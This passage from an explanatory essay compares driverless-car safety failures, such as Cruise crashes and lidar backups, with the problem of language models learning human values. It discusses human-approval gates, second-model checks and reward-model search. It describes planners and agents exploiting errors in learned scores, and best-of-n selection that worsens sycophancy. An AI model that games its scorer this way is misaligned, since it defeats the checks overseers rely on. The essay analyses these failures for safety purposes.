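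The contrast has limits. Many important driving errors, such as Waymo's school-bus violations, don't cause a crash. And some questions about values do have clear answers, such as whether advice should reverse when someone rewords the question.

Disagreement also makes "departing from human values" harder to define. If 60% of people think a doctor should tell a patient something and 40% think the doctor shouldn't, any definite answer departs from somebody's values. On such questions, a developer can reasonably check whether a model's answers stay within the range that thoughtful people would accept, but can't expect them to match the values of humanity as a whole. Disputed labels therefore make real errors harder to find and correct, and make some apparent errors debatable.

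### Backup sensors and rules

A driverless car that puts an object in the wrong category may still be safe, because lidar can measure how far away the object is. Shladover argues that driving software needs explicit safety rules and shouldn't rely on machine learning alone. The car that stopped for the cyclist is an example of such rules working.

However, a backup helps only if the rest of the system uses its output. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. According to Cummings, Cruise attributed the crash to a model that used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the back of the bus would be. The lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the model rejected its data.

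Cars can also stop when they are unsure, but stopping isn't always safe. In June 2022, another Cruise car braked halfway through a left turn because it predicted that an oncoming car was about to turn. The oncoming car was going too fast to turn, and it drove into the Cruise car. Another time, about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's remote operations centre and trapped a driver among them.

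Some of the safeguards used in cars have equivalents for language models. A developer can require human approval before an agent sends money or deletes files, and that rule works however the agent understands the request. A rule for honesty or kindness is much harder to write, which is why developers want the model to learn those concepts. Lidar is useful partly because it works so differently from a camera. A second language model can check the first one's answers, but if both learned from similar text and human judgments, they may make the same mistakes.

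Stopping is also more disruptive for an agent that has already moved half of a company's files than for a chatbot, which can simply refuse. Even so, Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues reported in 2025 that telling agents they could quit risky tasks made them noticeably safer and barely less helpful.

On balance, cars have better independent checks than language models do, at least for the subtler values. A wrong category is therefore more likely to affect what a language model does than what a car does, though this doesn't mean that language models are more likely to learn one.

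### Rare cases found by searching

Drivers mostly meet unusual situations by accident. If a learned category differs from the human one in one of every million situations, a car that meets situations at random will encounter a mismatch about once per million.

An agent that chooses among many possible plans is in a different position. If it examines a million plans and picks the one that scores highest by its learned standard, the chance that at least one of them is a mismatch is

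1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With ten million plans, the chance of finding at least one mismatched plan is more than 99.99%. If mismatched plans get the highest scores, the agent will pick one whenever it finds one. A category that looks nearly perfect in a random sample can therefore fail most of the time when an agent searches enough plans. If mismatched plans score no better than the others, searching more plans doesn't raise the failure rate.

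The harmful version has already occurred on a small scale in planning programs. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers used learned models of physics to plan a robot's movements in a pushing task. With some of the models, the planner found sequences of movements that scored well because the model wrongly predicted, for example, that an object would move before anything touched it. The almost invisible changes that make image networks misclassify photographs are similar, because researchers find them by searching and they hardly ever occur in ordinary photographs.

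How much this matters depends on whether future AI systems will search in this way. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists holes in the standard argument that superhuman AI systems threaten humanity's existence. As the essay outlines it, the argument begins with the expectation that these systems will be goal-directed, partly because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable.

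Katja Grace compared human values to human faces. Nobody can write out everything that makes a face look right, and a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators learned to produce convincing faces. She suggested that AI might learn values equally well. Soares was unconvinced, and asked whether the image that a network scored as *most* face-like would look human. Generators usually produce typical faces, so their success is good evidence that networks can learn a complicated category, but it doesn't show what happens when a system looks for the most extreme example of that category.

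Current language models fall somewhere between producing typical outputs and searching for high-scoring ones. A chatbot that writes one answer mostly produces something typical of its training. Developers are searching when they generate many answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. In the sycophancy experiment by Shapira and colleagues, this kind of search made the answers worse or better depending on what the scores rewarded.
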